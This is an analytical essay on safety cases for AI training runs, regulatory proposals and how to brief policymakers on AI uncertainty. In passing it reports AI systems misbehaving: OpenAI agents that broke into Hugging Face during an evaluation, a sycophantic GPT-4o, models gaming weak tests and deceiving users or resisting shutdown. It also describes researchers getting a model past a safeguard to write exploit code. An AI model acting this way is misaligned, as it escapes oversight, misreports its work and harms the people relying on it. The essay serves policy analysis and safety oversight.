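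A safety case consists of a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the invented service, one claim might be that it won't give criminals useful help in breaking into banks. The developer's evidence might be that an older model failed all 50 tasks in a hacking test. The developer then has to explain why the tasks resemble breaking into a real bank, why the testers got the old model to perform as well as it could, and why the new one won't do much better. The developer also has to allow for luck, since a model that succeeds 6% of the time would still fail all 50 tasks about one time in 22.

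People sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published outline that claims a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

Before training, a developer can sometimes show that a model will be too weak to do serious harm, if testers have thoroughly tested a stronger model and found it harmless. A university that plans a run with a thousandth of the compute of well-tested public models could make this case in a page. The developer of a frontier model usually can't, because no stronger model exists. The claim also goes out of date as post-training methods improve, which is why METR's template for less advanced developers requires new tests after six months.

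A developer might instead argue that the new model closely resembles one it has already tested. If the new model uses last year's training method with slightly more text, last year's test results should be good evidence about it, though better evidence about its abilities than its conduct. It is hard to say how similar the two models must be, because small changes can alter conduct. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o came from a few changes that had each looked beneficial, and in the insecure-code experiments, changing the wording of the users' requests determined whether the model became broadly malicious.

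Claims about the developer's own arrangements are easier to check. A reviewer can find out before the run who has the power to stop it, which tests are ready and whether enough staff are free to read the results.

Until the model exists, the developer can't support the claims that matter most for a capable model: that it won't try to get around its restrictions, that its refusals will withstand determined users, or that it will delete data without permission in fewer than one session in a million. The developer can only write down each claim with the test result that would refute it, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the result.

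### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI partly accepted this kind of discipline when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

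The word "continuing" makes the demand easier to meet. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a base model already exists and testers can examine it again during the run. The documents can then include test results for the model itself, which a filing made before pretraining could not.

Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. These cases concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy, and the evidence tends to be that testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. For an AI model, it might record why the developer removed material about weapons from the pretraining data, or how managers weighed an architecture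 that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A design document is the natural place to record both decisions.

They also warn against "paper safety", in which a company fills in the forms to confirm a decision it has already made. They point out that the usual reason for adopting safety cases is their record in other industries. That record does not count in favour of AI companies that borrow the name but leave out the methods.

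I find this persuasive about procedure, but an AI developer, unlike an aircraft engineer, can't calculate how a design decision will affect the finished product. Starting the safety case earlier would give reviewers a better record of the developer's reasons, but the early evidence would still be weaker than an engineer's.

### Small runs before a large one

OpenAI had already tried to gather evidence before such a decision. In August 2026, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its coming Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".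 OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, says the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

How much a clean small run proves depends on whether the fault would show up at that size. Suppose the large run has a probability b of producing a model with a serious fault, and that small runs would reveal such a fault with probability s and never give a false alarm. After clean results, the probability of a fault is

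b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + 1 − b).

If the risk before testing (b) is 5% and the tests have a 60% chance of detecting a real problem (s), clean results lower the risk to 2.1%. If s is only 10%, they lower it to 4.5%, which is hardly worth the effort of testing.

The value of a hold can be estimated from the same numbers. If an undetected fault would cost $1 billion and the developer can repair every fault it finds, small runs save b × s × $1 billion on average, which is $30 million when s is 60% and $5 million when it is 10%. All these figures are invented. Nobody knows s for a new kind of fault, and it may sometimes be low, because some abilities appear only in large models and a trial with ten agents would probably not have shown what 1,200 agents could organise between them.

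In September, weeks after restarting the held run, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work. Since then, it has routinely decided in stages whether to proceed with a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by the company's own employees, and another to move from there to release to outsiders.

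In a similar, earlier decision, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if that work isn't good enough by January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic could not test a model it had not yet trained, so it looked at its own preparations and decided that they weren't ready.

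### The executive order and Claude Fable 5

Governments face the same choice with less information. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls the same month, days after Anthropic launched them. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

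The reason was a gap in one of Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited them. Anthropic said they had only asked it to fix the flaws in a program. It disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. Fable 5's design documents could hardly have revealed the gap, but a careful reader might have foreseen that a filter would have trouble distinguishing requests to repair software from requests to attack it, a difficulty the invented service shares.

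Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, responded in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the order had in practice created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Besides Fable 5, he cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which seemed to be going to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed.

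The charge that no published standard governed these decisions is well supported. Anthropic said that its negotiation with the government had no rules, protocol or playbook. The company is an interested party, but the legal basis also supports the charge, since officials had stretched export rules written for physical goods to cover an online service. The government may have had a private standard, because the order relied on a classified testing programme, but developers can't design a model to pass a test they aren't allowed to read.

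Ball's broader claims are weaker. Lutnick acted under export-control law, so the suspension shows that the US government can stop a model, but not that the executive order turned voluntary tests into a licensing requirement. Anthropic also got its models back within weeks, so the government didn't always refuse.

### What the proposals would require

Several company heads and legislators have proposed a more orderly process. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan in July 2026, about a month after the suspension. He wants a standards body modelled on the organisation that supervises stockbrokers in the United States. AI companies would fund it, the government would back it, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities.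 Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States.

With such a body, Anthropic would have known beforehand which tests Fable 5 had to pass. The plan would not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face, because those agents were not up for release.

Amodei wants more power for the government. In June, alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed compulsory tests by outside experts and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The invented model passes the compute test, so whether the rules covered its developer would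 depend on the developer's AI income and research spending. Amodei compared the tests to the inspections aircraft undergo before they enter service.

His second essay on pacing AI development, published on 30 November 2026, asks for evidence much earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release.
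- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
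- Regulators could block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he names no levels.

When training starts, an assessor can inspect the security and monitoring because they already exist. Alignment is a property of the finished model, so the first assessment of it would be a forecast. Evaluators inside the company could improve that forecast because they would see the small training runs and past alarms that companies leave out of their filings. The waiting period produces a different kind of evidence by giving people time to study a model before it helps shape the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, during which models it judges safe for internal use can still work on safety and security.

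Amodei suggests that a qualified agency, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could set the capability levels. Ball wrote in June that officials had dismissed the centre's new head within days and reportedly ordered its staff to stop work. An agency in that condition could not judge a frontier safety case.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They propose limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably detect unsafe behaviour in a model. They favour the perplexity measure that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, together with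 other evaluations.

A developer could forecast a model's perplexity before a training run, with some error, and so estimate when the model would reach a limit. The developer would need to train the model before it could show that people can monitor it. Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between companies, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

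In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* says the act would require audits and assessments according to a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

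Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. The summary of their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The ban would apply however good the safety case was, but someone would still have to decide before a run whether the planned system would meet the definition, and a forecast of loss is not enough to decide this. In Britain, a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel addresses part of the problem by also letting the government restrict "precursors" of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives Sobel's bill little chance of becoming law.

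| Proposal | What the developer must produce | When | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | results of tests for dangerous abilities | up to 30 days before release | a standards body funded by the companies |
| Amodei, November 2026 | risk assessments, outside tests, access for evaluators | from the start of training | a government agency and licensed testers |
| Altman and Brockman | proof of sufficient safeguards | before each threshold of capability | not specified |
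| Frontier Act | audits and assessments of the company | depends on the company's size and resources | licensed assessors and the commerce secretary |
| Sanders and Casar | nothing would be enough | before development | Congress, through the definition in the law |

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Estimates of the chance that both of the invented service's filters miss an attack ran from one in a million to one in 200. Suppose the law sets the limit at one in 10,000. With the same file, the service can't start if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but it goes ahead if the regulator must show that the risk is above it.

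Altman and Brockman put the burden of proof on the developer, as aviation regulators do. The Frontier Act puts it on the government for the most drastic step and requires the danger to be "imminent", which is a high standard. A commerce secretary who read the invented sheet might expect trouble from the model, but would find it hard to call the danger imminent when the model would not be ready for months.

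### Objections to licensing

Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, but he worries about the harm a system of approvals would do. Developers recover much of the expense of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay makes that expense harder to recover. He also fears that officials would restrict the strongest models to a few companies and agencies that are already powerful. He thinks nobody can work out what good safeguards look like without experience of how people use the models.

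The Fable 5 episode partly supports his last point, since Amazon's researchers within days found a weakness that Anthropic had not fixed before the launch. But during those days every other user could have exploited the same weakness. Learning from use works well when each mistake does limited damage, but much less well when a mistake could help someone make a biological weapon.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while asking for exemptions from competition law, and said this might look like "moat digging". Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies, so they would spare today's small firms, but a small firm that grew into a rival would face costs that the leaders could more easily afford.

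After Fable 5 was suspended, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become a tool to use against any company "that becomes inconvenient". TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would leave those powers in place. A published test would make an arbitrary decision easier to recognise, but a determined administration could still ignore the test.

### Objections that the plans are too weak

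Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much. He says that comparable international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because countries faced consequences for breaking their rules. Hassabis expects his tests to become compulsory in time, but until then a company with a worrying model could decline to share it.

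Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's waiting periods in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He says the industry could still get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human help, and nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a new generation takes 240 days without that help and 120 days with it. A 14-day wait lengthens the shorter cycle to 134 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it to between 180 and 210. Even the longest wait leaves development faster than it was without AI, which supports Yoon's point, and older models could go on helping during the wait. The wait does guarantee people some time with each new model, which was Amodei's main purpose.

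Zvi Mowshowitz broadly supports Amodei's list but asks who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and whether it was good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says a company determined to game such a report could do so. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy. He has also seen AI companies give evaluators less access than employees have, to protect commercial secrets.

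Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of Amodei's ideas but doesn't believe that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it had supported was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls that draft a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's position on the next bill will show whether it supports that approach or still favors overriding state laws.

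Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They expect regulators to end up giving official approval to companies that proceed dangerously, because scientists don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a future model will pose. This could happen if an agency approved training runs based on a design document. The agency could avoid it by refusing every run that the developer could not show to be safe. That might stop nearly all of today's frontier runs, and Amodei has called a general pause both infeasible and undesirable.

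## Explaining the risks to government advisers

Few of the ministers and legislators who decide on rules for AI will read a design document. They rely on advisers: chief scientists in government departments, legislators' staff, expert panels, and public bodies that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A panel may work on a review for months, while an MP's assistant may have one afternoon. Both have to turn a forecast into advice on whether to act, wait for a test or do nothing, so they need to know which parts of the forecast are well supported.

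Some of the people advising governments know little about AI. In September 2023 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, complained to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the US government's national advisory committee on AI had no active AI researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also described long meetings at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on a one-sentence definition of AI. The definition then in force covered only systems with objectives set by humans, which Russell thought excluded ChatGPT. Some countries wanted to count only systems that keep learning after release, which he thought would exclude about 99% of all AI. He wanted governments to have experts on hand every day because he thought occasional hearings weren't enough.

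### How five briefings put the limits of prediction

In September 2022 Anthropic condensed the paper by Ganguli and colleagues into a short memo for policymakers. Anthropic wrote that general performance improves predictably with model size, data and compute, but that developers "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge". It also argued, as most later briefings do not, that predictable gains make large models a safer investment, so more organisations will build them despite the potential for harm. It recommended better testing tools, more computing power for universities and research on sudden jumps in ability. It also suggested trying out new forms of governance, but did not propose a limit on training.

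The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, explains why it matters how well a model predicts the next word. Models that do this better also tend to do better on average across many tasks, but that average doesn't predict how they will do on a particular real-world problem. The paper adds that researchers disagree about how to interpret apparent jumps in ability. A minister with time for only one explanation could still use this one. It is dated in one respect, because it describes pretraining as the stage where models learn most of their core abilities, and post-training has since become much more important.

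Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 review and add that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make sudden abilities easier to forecast. In their example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This example is useful for advisers because the improvement came from how people used the models. They make no policy recommendations. They present four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration, and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

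Even a review this careful can mislead someone who copies a number from it into a note. The compute for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 according to one chapter's summary, but roughly 3,000-fold according to the main text, if growth continues at five times a year. Three years of growth at that rate gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the two figures probably start from different years. The review also reports that the length of programming task AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a lower standard of success, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Five doublings, from half an hour to 16 hours, take almost three years at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

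The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a booklet for US policymakers, came out of a joint project with the Future of Life Institute in May 2026. It doesn't mention scaling laws, and it attributes the uncertainty about AI systems to their opacity and to abilities that change faster than anyone can collect evidence about them. A reader could conclude that nothing about a new model can be calculated.

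The booklet is better at explaining why experts disagree. Some think AI is mostly hype, some expect superintelligence, and others see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. Given the same evidence on hacking, the three groups can differ on whether to do little, strengthen defences or rewrite the law. An adviser who knows which view a witness holds can better understand that witness's recommendation.

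Russell gave the Lords a much starker account, telling them that developers are in effect designing nuclear reactors without knowing how they work, how to turn them off or whether they will explode. He used the comparison to argue about the burden of proof. A nuclear regulator asks the builder to show that a design will hardly ever fail, and Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, completed his point by saying that without that proof, "You cannot build the nuclear plant."

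The comparison makes the rule clear but exaggerates how little developers know. They can forecast a model's loss, test the model before release and switch off a service they run. Russell's own proposals relied on tests. He wanted to disqualify any system that copied itself or broke into another computer during training or testing. That rule would have disqualified the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face three years later.

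Another of his comparisons would be more useful in a briefing. If seagulls fly into one aircraft's engine, nobody expects seagulls everywhere to start doing the same. Software is different because every copy has the same weaknesses, so whatever makes one copy fail can make the others fail too.

Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, told the same hearing that he saw no strong risk of human extinction from language models. Russell replied that he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the day, but he worried about what researchers would build next. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. Russell expected somewhat longer, but couldn't say with certainty that it would be more than 20. The committee had asked whether the risk was "limited" or "existential", which made the two men sound further apart than they were. A month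 earlier, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that this kind of disagreement confuses people who don't follow the field. They contrasted AI with climate science, where most experts at least agree on which risks matter most.

### What lawmakers asked and misunderstood

The most detailed accounts of private briefings come from Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks, and many people welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems.

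García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that parliamentarians had been thinking of ordinary software and were surprised that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. She also quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress unaware that people can't simply read how a language model works.

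To someone used to ordinary software, "ask before deleting anything" in a design sheet looks like a line of code that the system must obey. An adviser should explain early on that it describes an aim of training.

Other listeners doubted that the technology was strong enough to worry about. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One parliamentarian trusted a company's board to stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. But a board can only act on risks it hears about, and before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue.

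A parliamentarian interrupted one briefing halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since mentioned possible next steps earlier in her meetings. She also found that comparisons with bridges or medicines could use up the time because the conversation drifted to those subjects.

These accounts cover only the people who agreed to meet her, and she notes that parliamentarians are too polite to say a briefing wasted their time. She therefore judges success by what they do afterwards, and about one in three of those in the first group publicly supported the campaign. This is good evidence that the briefings persuaded people, but it doesn't show how well they understood the science. She usually opens with a list of famous scientists and company heads who have warned of extinction, from which listeners learn who is worried but not what anyone can predict.

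Meetings seem to achieve more than letters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from UK subscribers directly won only five to ten supporters. But meetings can be very short. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes "quickfire" sessions in which Oxford researchers briefed MPs and peers on access to frontier AI.

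After a long answer from Blunsom, Baroness Harding checked her understanding by asking whether he had just said that language models shouldn't make decisions with serious consequences for people. He said yes, and contrasted buying shoes with getting medical advice. An adviser can check a minister's understanding by asking the minister to explain the risk back.

### "Grown, not built" and "black box"

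García Martínez recommends the phrase "AI is grown, not built" because lawmakers can remember and repeat it. It corrects the idea that engineers write a model's behaviour line by line and conveys that there is no blueprint.

Calling AI systems "grown" understates how predictable some results of training are. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss more precisely than gardeners can forecast a harvest. The word also hides how much people build. Engineers choose the data and the rewards, and they write the software that gives this report's hypothetical system a command line. If the system wipes a customer's database through a permission it never needed, "grown" makes a design mistake sound like something nobody could have prevented.

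Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, took the opposite view when she told a group of UK parliamentarians in 2017 that people build AI deliberately and are therefore responsible for it from the start. She also opposed reducing companies' liability for systems they can't predict, arguing that this would reward poor engineering. "Grown, not built" is a fair description of the weights, and Bryson's point applies to the product as a whole. A more accurate sentence for a minister might be "The developer can predict roughly how good the model will be on average, but not everything it will be able to do."

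*AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses the phrase "grown, not built" to introduce the limits of testing. It argues that one lie in 100 tests is enough to show that a model can lie, while 100 tests without a lie show only that it didn't lie in those situations. This is right if the tests leave out whole kinds of situation. But if they are a random sample of real use, 100 tests without a lie mean, with 95% confidence, that the model lies less than about 3% of the time. That limit would be reassuring if the failure were a rude answer, but not if it were a lost database.

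Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that researchers can measure everything inside a neural network with perfect precision but have difficulty making sense of the measurements. A network stores more concepts than it has units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. By the time he wrote, researchers had found tens of millions of separate "features" in models such as Claude and GPT-4, but these were a small fraction of the total. Ball was replying to a US Senate roadmap on AI policy that used the phrase "black box", which suggests that nobody can inspect the system, to argue that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates.

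Ball thinks developers will make models fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, but may never make them perfectly predictable. He draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that even someone with complete information about certain systems can find out what they will do only by running them. If this is true of language models, it is a strong reason not to replace tests with design documents.

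Being unable to predict a system's individual decisions doesn't rule out forecasting its average behavior. Engineers can calculate the pressure in a tank of gas, even though nobody can follow every molecule. Ball argues that intelligent systems need the freedom to be unpredictable, but this doesn't follow for a product. A bank can restrict a system's access without predicting each of its decisions. Ball is right to advise legislators that a law demanding perfect explanations of neural networks will probably become outdated.

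Bryson argues that auditors can assess an AI system without knowing what its weights mean, just as they can audit accounts without examining the accountant's neurons. For the invented system, they could check the command log, permissions, training data records and test results. An auditor who knew nothing about weights could have seen much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach, such as the missing monitors.

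Before training, an auditor can check plans and permissions but not the model's conduct. A rule such as "follow the user's instructions" is also much more open to dispute than the detailed rules accountants use to judge whether a set of books is correct.

### Words and numbers for uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns a numerical range to each of its probability words, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. The estimates were closer to 50% than the writers intended, and they varied with the readers' own views on climate change. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same bias towards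 50% in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were closer to the intended probabilities when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

Many officials fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell little, if at all. Vague verbal warnings that a figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments concerned facts such as unemployment and the number of tigers, and the participants were members of the public. Forecasts of a new technology might be harder to convey, but these results give advisers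 no reason to leave out a range.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
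| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words such as "likely" because an exact figure such as 55% would usually suggest more precision than their evidence supports. The same word can cover different ranges on different scales. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British scale but not on the IPCC's, where "likely" starts at 66%. Budescu's results suggest printing the numerical range beside the word each time, even for readers who have the table of definitions.

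The scale works badly for rare disasters, because "remote chance" covers everything up to one in 20. Estimates of the chance that both of the invented service's filters miss an attack ran from one in a million to one in 200, and the scale calls all of these "remote". At 2,000 requests for attacks a day, the lowest estimate means one missed attack every 500 days and the highest means ten a day. For rare disasters, an adviser should instead give the expected number of failures over a stated period.

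Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. They can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An expert who has seen no tests of a new model might also give a 50% chance that it can hack into a bank, but with low confidence, because a single good test could change that estimate a lot. Readers can use the confidence rating to judge which estimates are firm enough to base policy on.

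The choice of method in Britain's National Risk Register can affect how AI risks are assessed. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate the likelihood of accidents as a percentage over five years, and that of malicious acts on the intelligence scale over two years. A criminal's use of the invented system to attack a bank would clearly be a malicious act. An attack that the model started by itself would fit neither category well, since it is hard to call it an accident and no person intended it.

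### A half-page note on the invented system

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. The following note applies this requirement to the invented design sheet. Its probabilities are illustrative judgements.

We advise letting training of the planned 400-billion-parameter coding system start once the developer has shown how it will protect the weights from theft. We also advise keeping the system off the open web until something checks its commands and outside testers have run the test described below. We have high confidence in what we calculated or read from the design sheet: pretraining will take about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the developer must notify the European Commission, and the system can run any command and reach other computers without human approval. We have moderate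 confidence in what we extrapolated from other models, which assumes that the developer's methods resemble those in published research. The model is almost certain (at least 95%) to be a capable programmer and highly likely (80–90%) to pass some weak tests without doing the job. Its average error in predicting text is likely (55–75%) to be between 1.8 and 1.95, but we can't infer from that what it will be able to do. We don't know whether the model could break into a well-defended bank, or how often it would attack a computer or delete data without being asked. We give no probabilities for these and would have low confidence in anyone's estimate. In the test that would change our advice, testers give the trained model its full tools and 1,000 attempts to break into a copy of a bank's network, cut off from the internet. If it succeeds even once, we will advise against offering customers a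 command line with web access. If it never succeeds and the check on commands works, we will support a limited release.

The note provides for only a limited release even if all 1,000 test attempts fail, because that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once.

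A writer could produce two much worse notes from the same sheet without inventing any facts about the design. The table lists each claim with its error.

| Subject | Alarming version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | "The model is nearly four times over the EU's danger line." **Error:** the line triggers closer scrutiny, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. | "The model is well below California's threshold, so it isn't in the dangerous class." **Error:** a model below the threshold can still be dangerous, and later training counts towards the total. |
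| Abilities | "Nobody has any idea what it will be able to do." **Error:** its average error is predictable within a range, and similar models program well. | "Engineers can predict its performance to within a few per cent." **Error:** this may be true of the average error but not of hacking. |
| Conduct | "It will cheat and turn on its users." **Error:** some cheating on weak tests is likely, but nothing in the sheet makes general malice likely. | "It is programmed to ask before deleting anything." **Error:** this is an aim of training, and nobody has measured how often the model follows it. |
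| Safeguards | "The filters will miss ten attacks a day." **Error:** this is the worst end of a range that also includes one every 500 days. | "The two filters will miss only one attack in a million." **Error:** this assumes that the filters fail independently, and it ignores attacks the model starts itself. |

Most of these claims are hard to catch because they start from something true. A reader who checked only the figures would confirm that 3.8 × 10^25 is nearly four times the EU's threshold. A better check is to ask whether someone calculated, extrapolated or assumed what each sentence says.

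### Briefers with an interest in the outcome

Many of the people offering to explain AI to a government want something from it. ControlAI's briefings support its campaign, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the group drew up the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the House of Lords, is also leading the effort through the group, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

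Technology companies have far more money than the people explaining the risks of AI to governments. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working in Washington in 2024 for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone. She also cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections to oppose politicians they consider unhelpful to AI. Several MPs and their staff told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

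Companies can sometimes benefit from raising alarm about their own models. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, and strict rules can be harder on smaller rivals. Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads talk about extinction to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists give the same warnings, as do former employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. This is a fair reply to the charge of hype, but sincere people can still be wrong about what a model will do.

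Anthropic, ControlAI and the Centre for Future Generations all tell policymakers that nobody can list a new model's abilities in advance, but they draw different conclusions from this. Anthropic's 2022 memo recommends better testing tools, ControlAI recommends a ban, and the Centre recommends liability rules and controls on hardware. An adviser can accept the forecast and still ask each group for the missing steps between it and the remedy.

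Agreement between briefings is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share contributors and studies. Yoshua Bengio commented on the UK government's 2023 paper and chairs the international review, to which Russell is a senior adviser. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, also worked on both documents, so the shared contributors include a critic. But five briefings that rely on the same experiments amount to one piece of evidence, because an error in those experiments could mislead all five.

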